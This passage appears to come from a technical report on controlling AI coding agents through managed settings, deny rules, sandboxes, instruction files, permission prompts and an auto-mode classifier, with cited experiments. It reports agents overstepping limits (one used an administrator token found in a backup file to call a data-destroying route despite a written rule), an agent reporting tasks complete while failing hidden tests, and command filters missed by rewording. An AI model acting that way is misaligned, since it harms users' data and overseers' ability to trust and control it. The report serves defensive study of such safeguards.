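  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
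    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowBypass": false
  }
}
```

Different components enforce these keys, and the protection that remains without them varies.

| Key | Component that enforces it | What remains if that component is absent |
|---|---|---|
| `deny`, for the database command | Client | The database server's check on the agent's credentials |
| `deny`, for the credentials folder | Client, for its own file-reading tool | Ordinary file permissions, which let the engineer's programs read the folder |
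| `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Client | Limits on credentials, but no guarantee that anyone sees a prompt |
| `defaultMode` | Client, at the start of a session | The developer's own choice of mode |
| `allowedMcpServers` | Client | The tool server's own login check and any network gateway |
| `sandbox` | Operating system, once the client has set the sandbox up | If the operating system can't provide a sandbox, the client stops the agent; a client without the policy may start no sandbox at all |

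**Denied commands and files.** One `deny` rule blocks `dropdb`, a command that deletes a PostgreSQL database. Before running any command, the client compares the command's text with the rule's pattern and refuses if they match, even if another rule would allow it. The other `deny` rule covers the folder where AWS's tools usually keep credentials.

A rule against reading a file may not cover every way a coding agent can read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which compares six clients, explains that a client can check each use of its own file tools, but that these checks don't cover programs the agent runs through the shell, the operating system's command line. OpenAI documents this limit for Codex on Windows, where a managed ban on reading a file applies to the client's own tools but not to programs in the shell. In Copilot, an administrator can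 extend the ban to those programs by also listing the folder among the sandbox's denied paths, which the operating system enforces.

**Bypass mode.** The `disableBypassPermissionsMode` setting removes the client options that let an agent run commands, open files and fetch web pages without asking. Any managed source can turn this setting on, and no other source can turn it off. Copilot's command-line client applies the setting even if an administrator misspells its value.

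Setting the **default mode** to "manual" makes new sessions start in a mode where the agent asks for approval. This is the weakest key in the policy because a developer can switch to any mode the company still permits, and a resumed session keeps its previous mode.

**Tool servers.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A program that offers such tools is an MCP server. The example permits only remote servers at the company's own address. An administrator can also approve a local server by the exact command that starts it, or a server by name. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) calls the name a convenience, not a security control, because users choose the names.

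**Required sandbox.** When `failIfUnavailable` is true, the client blocks the model and its tools on a machine that can't run the sandbox. Without it, the client may reject the server's sandbox requirement on such a machine. The `allowBypass` setting can stop a developer from approving individual commands to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a similar division between a local sandbox that the operating system enforces and a separate policy for when the agent must ask.

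Nothing in the example is enforced at the company's code repositories or its cloud provider. GitHub's server can deliver the policy, but the client has to enforce it. Vendors do enforce some rules themselves. Once a company adds `sandbox` to its policy, GitHub blocks connections from clients too old to support it. Anthropic's website checks any plugin source added there against the company's approved list. These checks only limit which software can connect or what it can install, so a company still needs branch protection and restricted credentials to protect its repositories and production systems.

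### Why command patterns are a weak boundary

`Shell(dropdb *)` is an enforced rule because the client applies it regardless of the model's output. It is weak because the client checks only a command's text, not its effect on the company's database.

Many commands can have the same effect. An operating system has several tools that change or remove the same data, database programs include their own, and anyone can write another. An administrator can prohibit only the commands they think of. A command's effect can also vary with its arguments and, as in the earlier "make clean" example, with the files around it.

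Rules that permit commands have the same weakness. A rule that permits an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python, permits almost anything that code can do within the limits of the credentials and the sandbox. Build tools and test runners raise a similar problem because they run code from the project, and the agent's job is to edit that code.

Vendors have put considerable work into these filters. Zhong and colleagues counted 122 default rules in about 5,600 lines of code for Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, 120 rules in about 4,700 lines for Codex, and none for Cursor. They also analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. Filters that judged a command by its text and missed its effect contributed to 52 of these cases, and rules on the client's own file tools that did not cover shell commands contributed to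 77.

These are counts of published failures, so they show how filters fail but not how often. People rarely file a bug report when a filter stops a harmful command, and users of some products may report problems more readily than users of others.

Anthropic describes the same limitation in its advice to administrators. A rule against `curl`, a program for transferring data over networks, matches the command only as Claude writes it. For network restrictions that don't depend on the command's wording, Anthropic recommends the sandbox.

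Patterns still help against ordinary mistakes. An agent that wrongly decides to delete a database will often propose the usual command, and the rule will stop it. The agent may word its next attempt differently, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. In Copilot, once the policy contains any permission rule, an operation that matches no rule normally requires approval. A missed pattern therefore usually leads to a prompt, and the database's safety then depends on how carefully the person answering it reviews the command.

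### Where the policy does not reach

The simplest gap is a machine that never gets the policy file. GitHub states that a policy delivered by file covers only the machines to which the company distributes it. The company may miss a contractor's laptop or a newly built test machine, and the agent there will run normally without the policy.

Clients often impose stricter limits when a policy file is broken than when it is missing. Claude Code refuses to start if a managed file is not valid JSON, the policy's file format, but runs without that source if the file does not exist. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes similar behavior in its coding agent, CoCo. A malformed file puts CoCo's command-line client in a restricted mode with a banner, while a missing file leaves the user's own defaults in force. Someone will therefore notice a typing error in the policy within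 minutes, but a failure to deliver the file can go unnoticed for months.

Sessions on a managed machine may not receive the server's policy either. Anthropic treats a company's developer console and its claude.ai account as separate organizations, so a policy that the administrator writes in claude.ai does not reach an automated build job that signs in with a console key. This gap is easy to overlook because nobody watches the job as it runs. The administrator can put a managed file on the machine that runs the job. Sessions that use Claude through another cloud provider don't download the server's policy, and neither do sessions in Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app.

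**Agents from different vendors** need separate policies. GitHub lets customers assign work to its own Copilot cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* warns that disabling Copilot's cloud agent does not disable the others. An administrator who turned off the Copilot agent after an incident might reasonably but wrongly believe that agents could no longer change the company's code.

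VS Code has a better default for this problem. It can run sessions with several agent programs, which Microsoft calls harnesses. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that the editor disables the Claude and Codex harnesses whenever Copilot's managed settings apply, because those harnesses cannot enforce the settings. An administrator can re-enable them, but their sessions then run without Copilot's managed controls on permissions, sandboxing, tool servers and plugins. An older harness called Local, which Microsoft plans to remove by February 2027, also does not enforce the managed sandbox and permission rules that depend on Copilot's newer software. An organization that keeps Local as its default therefore loses those protections in Local sessions, even though the policy is present on the machine.

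A product may also read a setting but not enforce it. Snowflake's managed file can contain a permission rule that limits which customer accounts the agent may connect to. The command-line client enforces this rule, but the desktop app only reads it. Snowflake has another key for the same purpose that works in both. An administrator who chose the permission rule and checked only that the file was in place would not notice that the desktop app doesn't enforce it.

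### GitHub's rollout in 2026

Coverage also depends on when a vendor adds each client. GitHub built up its managed settings for Copilot over the summer of 2026. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* came first, and *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* followed two weeks later.

| Date | What administrators gained | Clients |
|---|---|---|
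| June 17 | A ban on bypass mode | Copilot CLI, VS Code |
| July 1 | General availability, with five keys | Copilot CLI, VS Code |
| July 8 | Delivery through device management and files | Copilot CLI, VS Code |
| July 27 | Managed settings in two more clients | Copilot app, cloud agent |
| August 3 | Different values for different teams | Copilot CLI, VS Code, Copilot app, cloud agent |
| August 6 | Lists of permitted and blocked tool servers | Copilot CLI, VS Code, Copilot app |
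| August 18 | Controls on plugins, tool servers, usage data and permission modes | JetBrains editors |
| September 8 | Managed sandbox policies, in public preview | JetBrains editors |

The ban on bypass mode therefore did not cover developers who used Copilot in editors made by JetBrains until two months after it launched. During that time, GitHub (2026) increased the risk in those editors by adding a preview of the Claude agent that always ran in bypass mode, automatically approving every file edit and tool call. It added the preview on June 22, five days after announcing the ban for its first two clients. GitHub disclosed the use of bypass mode in the announcement, and business customers could use the preview only if an administrator had enabled preview features. But an administrator who had already enabled them for another reason would have had to read the release notes to learn that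 the agent ran in bypass mode.

When GitHub added the Copilot app and the cloud agent in July, it told customers that their governance was "only as strong as its least-covered surface". On the same day, it gave the app and the command-line client separate access switches. Access to the app had previously depended on the client's policy, so the change gave companies finer control but also one more setting to check. GitHub extended the ban on bypass mode to JetBrains editors in August and added sandbox policies in September. The ban still does not apply to the cloud agent, which has no interactive prompts to bypass.

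Team settings created another way for restrictions to loosen. An administrator can let a team replace selected values, and GitHub said in August that a person in several teams gets the least restrictive value for each key. Its example was a team of "AI Pioneers" allowed to use bypass mode. Under GitHub's current reference, a team can no longer restore bypass mode once any layer has disabled it. Administrators may need to retest keys they have already configured, because the behavior of a key can change.

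### How much central settings contribute

Central settings are probably worth the trouble. An administrator can remove bypass mode from every supported client in one edit, instead of asking each developer not to use it and trusting the answers. New employees start with the same restrictions as everyone else, if their machines receive the policy. Developers who don't think about security get a safer default than they would have chosen.

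Revocation is also fast compared with most company policy changes. If the payments company learns that one of its approved tool servers has been compromised, it can block the server, and Copilot clients will normally receive the change within about an hour. Claude Code also checks for updates hourly, although some settings take effect only at the next launch. An hour is far too slow to stop an incident like the PocketOS deletion, but it can prevent a similar incident on a second team later that day.

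The argument against counting managed settings as oversight is that they mostly document what the company intended. Anthropic describes its server-delivered settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a laptop that the company doesn't manage, a user can get around them without administrator rights. Settings delivered through device management are harder to change because the operating system protects them, but a developer with administrator rights can still edit them. Managed settings for Claude Code also don't apply when a developer calls the same model from another program.

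Managed settings therefore fail at least two of Anderson's requirements for a mechanism. A user with administrator rights can tamper with them, and an agent running in a different client never invokes them. The agent usually has the developer's access, so it can also change any settings file that the developer can change. GitHub (2026) requires the system's administrator account to own a managed file and rejects files that any user can write to.

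Central control also creates a security risk, because some of Claude Code's managed settings make the client run commands on the developer's machine. Someone who took over the administrator's account could use them to run commands on many laptops at once. In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks the developer to approve such settings when they arrive from the server, and exits if the developer refuses. An unattended run cannot show that request, so it applies the settings for that run without approval.

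Both arguments are right, but about different settings, because a managed setting is about as strong as the control it turns on. Requiring a sandbox makes the operating system enforce restrictions, which doesn't rely on anyone's attention. Banning bypass mode restores permission prompts, which help only if people answer them well. Prohibiting a command pattern adds a text filter that will catch some mistakes. A company with limited time should start by requiring the sandbox and making sure the client refuses to run without it.

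By the measure introduced earlier, a required sandbox could prevent a much larger share of the harm it targets than a ban on bypass mode would. Suppose the policy reaches 95% of developers' laptops and 80% of the agent sessions on those laptops use a client that enforces it. Coverage is then 76% (0.95 × 0.80). If the ban leads to prompts, and developers catch harmful commands at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's planted test, it prevents about 10% of harmful commands (0.76 × 0.136). For harm that a sandbox would reliably block, such as writing to files outside the project, a required sandbox would prevent close to 76%. The coverage figures are invented, and the planted test may not match a particular company's work. Still, the comparison suggests that even a perfectly enforced setting can contribute little if it leaves the decision to an inattentive person.

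Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how much harm managed settings prevent. The study by Zhong and colleagues comes closest, but it covers the filters and sandboxes that such settings configure and does not compare companies or machines with and without a central policy. Researchers could usefully give agents the same risky tasks on machines with and without such a policy and count the harmful actions that took effect. They would need to include the clients that developers actually use, since testing only one well-supported client would overstate coverage.

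A company can collect some of this evidence itself. Microsoft advises administrators to test each harness that developers use by trying a harmless operation the policy should block, and to repeat sandbox checks on remote machines and in containers. The tester should check whether the operation ran, since the agent's account may be wrong. Microsoft also cautions that a setting's presence on a machine does not prove that every harness enforces it in the same way. Even if a report shows that 98% of laptops have received the policy, the company still needs to see a test operation blocked to know that the policy works.

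## Written rules compared with enforced rules

The payments company has a managed deny rule against `dropdb`. A developer there could also write "never delete a database" in a file that the agent reads, but this written rule works only if the model follows it. Only the deny rule can stop a model that tries to run `dropdb` anyway, though a manager might list both as safeguards.

### Instruction files

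Developers put most written rules in an instruction file, a plain-text document of standing guidance usually stored with the project's code. Claude Code's format is CLAUDE.md. AGENTS.md is a shared format that many agents read. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md. Administrators can also send one CLAUDE.md to every machine in a company.

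Anthropic advises developers to add an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Many developers seem to work this way. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports a survey of 99 practitioners, who said they changed their rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding another prohibition.

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, from the folder where the developer launches it and from each folder above. It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when it opens a file there. Codex assembles its instructions once per run, before it starts work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It reads the developer's personal file first, then the project's.

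A rule can fail to load without anyone noticing. By default, Claude Code ignores a project's AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the same folder or above. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes therefore switches off the team's AGENTS.md in their own sessions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the Hermes client scans instruction files for planted commands and blocks the whole file if it finds a match. One suspicious phrase is enough to remove every rule in the file.

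Once a file has loaded, the model receives its text along with the developer's request, the code and the output of earlier commands. It chooses its next action based on all of this, and no separate program checks that action against the file's rules. Anthropic calls the files "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. These limits also apply to files sent from a central server. McMillan adds that the file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

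A company's written security policy also cannot stop staff from breaking it, but employees have other reasons to comply, such as training, colleagues who might notice, and the risk of losing their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, but it rereads its instructions every session, while an employee may have read the policy once in their first week. Research on how often employees comply has relied heavily on surveys in which staff describe their own conduct or intentions, so there is no dependable general rate to compare with the figures for agents.

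### How often agents comply

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files from public projects with the code changes that agents later made there. They used a language model to write a small checking script for each instruction, and could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied.

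Few instructions were near that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of them and never followed 37.3%. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, but the split persisted among instructions with at least five. A team that spot-checks a few rules could therefore easily miss the ones its agent always ignores.

The 59.8% figure is only a rough guide. In a manual check, 71.3% of the sampled scripts tested their instruction correctly. Some of the others were too strict, and many scripts passed a change by default when they found nothing relevant. The study also covers only instructions that leave a trace in the code, which excludes instructions such as "run the linter before committing". Of the 2,053 instructions, 18 concerned security.

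In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of one rule. They added a line to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, asking the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. A session passed only if every such function had the comment. They tested two Claude models in Claude Code and two models with public weights in the client qwen-code.

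| Model | Direct instruction | Instruction with a reason | "If you change a function..." | "Never change a function without..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 5 followed the rule in 71.6% of sessions when it was written as a direct instruction and in 17.3% when it was written as a prohibition. This is discouraging for developers who respond to each error by adding another "never" rule. But Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence in each style, and "never change a function without" is an awkward way to ask for a comment. Sonnet 5 might follow a plain ban on a command more often.

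Compliance also depends on whether a rule conflicts with the task. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a July 2026 study of open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. None of the four models it tested complied with rules that required them to decline to contribute, even when the prompt contained the exact text of the rules. Complying would have meant abandoning the assigned task.

Agents can also follow text too readily. Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex CLI instruction files that no longer matched the code. Without a corrective sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of choices. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

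### A rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes Xu and Wu's results and tests a rules file alongside an enforced control. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Claude Code worked on 20 small repositories, and the other three agents worked on 12 of them. Dhuri ran each agent with no instruction file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length, and scored the code with tests that the agents could not read.

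Three of the agents also did tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary. In one, a service refused a request, and an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the job. The enforced control was a gate, an ordinary program that sat between the agent and a mock service and blocked and logged requests on a fixed list. For these tasks, the rules file had one added sentence about the relevant boundary. Each cell in the table covers 15 runs, five by each agent.

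| Forbidden action | No file, behind the gate | Rules file, behind the gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the old route | Attempted in 1 run | None | Request arrived in 1 run |
| Calling a route that destroys data | None | Attempted in 1 run | Requests arrived in 3 runs |
| Sending data to an address in a planted instruction | Attempted in 2 runs | Attempted in 1 run | Requests arrived in 3 runs |
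| Adding an invented package | None (no gate) | None (no gate) | 1 package added |

With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, all with OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. With the neutral file and no gate, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused three of them. Dhuri's stricter measure counts only completed violations and includes the package task. By that measure, agents broke the rules in 4 of 60 runs, two with Codex CLI and two with OpenCode.

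One of the blocked runs resembles the PocketOS deletion. OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive route, one with an administrator's token that it had found in a backup file. In its final message, it cited the rule in AGENTS.md that requires a second person to confirm such a call. The agent had access to this rule throughout the run, but it was the gate that prevented the call.

These results do not show whether the rules file made crossings less likely. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file groups both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script left the gate on for both groups at the three boundaries that had one. The groups were also small, and zero attempts in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of about one in five. Dhuri deliberately turned off the agents' permission prompts, so the experiment did not test what those would have stopped. The gate's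 perfect record was expected, because Dhuri knew each forbidden request in advance and could list it.

The written rules may have had some effect, though five runs are too few to be sure. In the destructive task, OpenCode used a token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the rules file and in four with the neutral file. With the rules file, which prohibited using credentials not given for the task, no found token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. The gate's list covered the destructive route but not the token, so the prohibition may have prevented token use that the gate would have allowed.

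The rules file also did some harm. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. One rule required any operation that might be retried, such as a payment, to require a unique key from the caller, so that a repeated request would not charge a customer twice. Another rule required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked for. Codex CLI made the key mandatory in operations whose tasks had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI passed its own tests and reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests.

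The other three agents changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI's reading was defensible, since the file also said to use the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, and Dhuri's tests were based on a looser one. The drop came from 6 of 12 tiny repositories, each run once, so its size may not carry over to other projects. Still, Codex CLI read a sentence differently from the other three agents, whereas a gate applies the same list to all four.

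### How many written rules could be enforced

Teams might respond by turning their written rules into settings. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often Claude Code's built-in controls would allow this. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 sentences or lines with words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged whether a permission rule, mode or sandbox setting could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently labeled a sample of 180.

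Under the strictest standard, 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control. Under looser standards, 14% to 17% did. "Do not run rails credentials" has a matching control because a deny rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because no built-in control inspects the content of a commit. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" also has none, because a pattern that matches the command can't check whether a release is being cut.

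The 4.4% is the share of rules that a developer could have enforced fully with built-in controls. Yan did not measure how many rules developers did enforce. Some may never have turned the controls on, and others may have enforced rules outside the file, for instance with a secret scanner. The strict standard also does not count partial protection. A company could block `npm publish` for agents altogether and have a person publish releases, which would be safer than the written rule but would not count as a match.

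Most projects in the sample are young and obscure, and the extraction method found only about two thirds of the security rules in files that a practitioner read in full. The rate at an established company could be quite different. The study's finding about feedback probably applies more widely. A developer who writes a security rule in CLAUDE.md can't tell from the feedback they get, or from how strongly the rule is worded, whether any control supports it.

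### Permissions in public configuration files

A broader survey appears to show that projects rarely limit their agents at all. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public repositories in June 2026, partly to argue for a governance tool that Madatha designed. Only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%) declared permission scopes, which specify the tools or actions an agent may use, compared with 33% of the automated GitHub workflows in the same collection.

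The 0.5% figure comes from a weak parser that searched for text patterns in formats with no standard way to declare permissions. Madatha removed six false matches by hand but did not measure how many real declarations the parser missed. The paper also reports 37 raw matches in some places and 19 in another. Madatha calls the result "indicative", which seems fair. Even if the parser had missed nine declarations in ten, the true share would be only about 5%, so declarations are probably uncommon in these files.

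The agents may still have had limits. Many of the 6,145 files hold only prose guidance, where nobody would expect a permission setting. The survey did not cover AGENTS.md, and it could not cover managed settings, developers' personal settings or restricted credentials, which companies do not normally publish.

Madatha's main finding, that 10.1% of configuration files are exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, needs similar care because 24,436 of the files counted, about four fifths, are workflow files. The percentage therefore does not show how often people copy agent instructions in particular. For written rules, it is more useful to know that 58% of the agent files had never been revised. Half of the files were no more than about four months old, but Xu and Wu's experiment shows what can happen when the code changes and the instructions do not.

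### Which rules belong in text

Much of what a team wants from an agent can't be expressed as an access control. For example, "Round invoice totals only at the final step" applies to arithmetic inside a function that the agent must be able to edit. Written rules can also state the limits of a request, which was enough to stop Claude Code's out-of-scope actions in the *Overeager Coding Agents* tests. They are also cheap, since Dhuri's file added about 3 cents to a three-step task that cost 78 cents with Claude Code. The stronger models follow most written rules most of the time, at least when the rules are clear and do not conflict with the task.

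Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, recommends configuration and command rules for boundaries that software can enforce, and AGENTS.md for behavior. A program could check many other rules, but no built-in setting does. For these, a team can write a hook, a small program that can block an action. The client runs it at a fixed point, such as before each command. Tools such as ContextCov can generate some of these checks from AGENTS.md and run them outside the model. According to Dhuri, ContextCov achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

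The payments company might divide its rules like this:

| Rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Follow the project's naming style | Text, with code review to catch lapses |
| Round totals only at the final step | Text, and a test that fails if the total is wrong |
| Never commit a password | A scanner that blocks the commit, with the text as a reminder |
| Publish only when cutting a release | Credentials that let only the release process publish |
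| Never delete the production database | Credentials that don't permit it |

Whether a written rule is enough depends on what happens if the agent ignores it once. Even at Opus 5's best compliance rate in the marker test, 78%, the agent would break the rule in more than one session in five. That is tolerable when the result is a missing comment, which a reviewer can add before the merge, but not when it is a deleted database.

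## Permission prompts and automated approval

An agent can ignore a written rule, but it can't ignore a permission prompt, because the client won't run the command until a person approves it. Whether the prompt prevents harm depends on the person's answer. In August 2026, Anthropic published data on how well people answer these prompts, along with its decision to make an AI reviewer the default in Claude Code.

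### What the person sees and what an answer does

A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the command `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite" and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer yes or no, say yes and skip future prompts for `npm test *`, or say yes and switch to auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions instead.

The agent writes the description, so the developer judges the command partly by the agent's own account. The prompt doesn't list the files the command will change, which is why "make clean" was impossible to judge in the earlier example. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic shortened the prompts for shell commands and plans, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026). Shorter prompts are quicker to read, but the developer still has to work out what the command will do.

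Refusing a permission prompt takes more effort than approving it. Approving takes one keypress and lets the agent continue. A plain "no" stops the agent's turn, and a developer who wants the agent to continue in a different way has to type a reason.

When a developer chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a standing rule in a settings file at the root of the repository and applies it to every later session there. Test runners execute code that the agent can edit, so if a developer approves `npm test *` this way and the agent later rewrites the test script, the new version will run without a prompt. Approving several chained commands this way can save up to five rules at once. However, permission to edit files ends with the session, and the client offers a standing rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

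The client also needs a default for when nobody answers. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a July 1 update that let the agent continue without a person's direction after 60 seconds. The timeout applied to the agent's questions about the task, and Anthropic turned it off by default two versions later (release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). For the most destructive deletions in auto mode, such as erasing the developer's home folder, the client now refuses the command if nobody answers the terminal prompt during a two-minute countdown.

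### Approval fatigue

Long before coding agents, researchers studying browser warnings and app permissions found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. After enough harmless warnings, people dismiss them by reflex. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes the same habit in developers who approve agents' actions without inspecting the details.

Coding agents produce an unusually large number of permission prompts. Zhao analyzed logs of 52 real sessions containing 28,087 tool calls. A client that asked before every change would have interrupted 53.3% of those calls, an average of nearly 290 per session. With standing rules for common commands, the average would still have been about 150.

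Anthropic's usage data from mid-2026 show how developers respond:

| Behavior in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject when the agent asks for approval | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |
| Active command-line users who have written their own rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |

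The approval rate was 93% in March, but that alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. The hand-written rules are stronger evidence that developers find prompts a nuisance. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection that prompts offer for shell commands. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

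Turning prompts off may sometimes be sensible. A developer who runs the agent in a disposable container loses little by doing so, and Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from ones on a laptop that stores credentials.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

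The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which means that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

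If the person and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the person would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and the combined rate would have been about 90.5%. The person caught 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize.

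But even if the mistakes had been independent, that would have added only 1.5 points, so the main problem is that people caught so few commands. Neither reviewer stopped the remaining 110. To stop those, a company would need a control that doesn't depend on judging the command, such as credentials that don't permit the action.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the older research on habituation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect, people approved about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts is unlikely to be enough.

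The 13.6% rate is a doubtful estimate for working developers. The testers had no stake in the code, could not lose their own files and were paid to finish a task. An engineer with production credentials might read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real ones often look routine, as "make clean" does. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to change its default, and the result supports that change. Only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but a company shouldn't treat either number as a measurement of its own staff.

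### How much harm prompts prevent

The three-factor measure from the start of the report can combine these figures. Suppose that bypassed sessions contain a quarter of all harmful actions, that every other harmful action produces a prompt, and that nobody overrides a refusal:

0.75 × 0.136 × 1 = 0.10

Prompts would then prevent about 10% of the harm. At the 5% catch rate seen late in sessions, they would prevent about 4%. If standing rules also let through a third of the harmful actions in the remaining sessions, coverage would fall to 50%, and prompts would prevent about 7% at the average catch rate.

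These results are illustrative because they combine real usage with behavior in a test environment. A quarter of sessions also may not account for a quarter of the harm, since bypassed sessions may run longer and attempt more, or they may run in containers where less can go wrong.

The calculation also treats coverage and the catch rate as independent, although fatigue reduces both. If a company responds to an incident by requiring more prompts, its developers may read each one less carefully, and more of them may turn prompts off. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks entirely.

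Zhao proposes asking people for approval far less often. Aegis OS gives the agent an isolated copy of the project, lets it work there without prompts, and asks a person when the agent wants to copy its changes back or reach an unapproved website. On the same session logs, this reduced interruptions to 1.1% of tool calls, or about six per session. Zhao, who designed the system, did not test whether people would read the remaining requests carefully.

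### What auto mode checks

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for developers who wanted to leave an agent running without turning off every check. *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using the mode in isolated environments because its classifier could miss risky actions.

Each action goes through three steps, according to Anthropic's current documentation:

1. The client applies the company's and the developer's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action and an ask rule forces a prompt. A narrow allow rule lets the action run, but the client sets aside broad ones, such as a rule that permits any Python program.
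2. The client lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. Exceptions include changes to git's own data and the client's settings.
3. The classifier reviews most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests.

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, overwriting a repository's history and merging a pull request that no human has approved. It allows the agent to install libraries that the project already lists and to push code to most branches of the current repository, including the main one. In the invoice example, auto mode would therefore probably let the agent install the malicious testing library if a colleague had already added it to the project's list.

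The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's CLAUDE.md file, but the client withholds the agent's explanations and tool output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and that instructions planted in a file or web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans such content for planted instructions before the agent reads it.

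The disadvantage is that the classifier can lack information it needs. If the agent proposes "make clean", the classifier can take into account a recipe that the agent wrote during the session, but not one that was already in the project, because it doesn't receive it. The Caper experiment showed that such missing information matters, and Claude Code supplies it in a few cases. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, the client checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

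A developer can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which the classifier treats as a reason to block pushes. But the instruction is ordinary text, and the client may drop it when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns which rule applied and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the client goes back to asking the person for approval. If the person approves the next action, auto mode resumes. If an automated run has nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

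### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic has published several measurements of the classifier:

| Test | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that exceeded what an employee had authorized, March 2026 | 52 | 17% missed |
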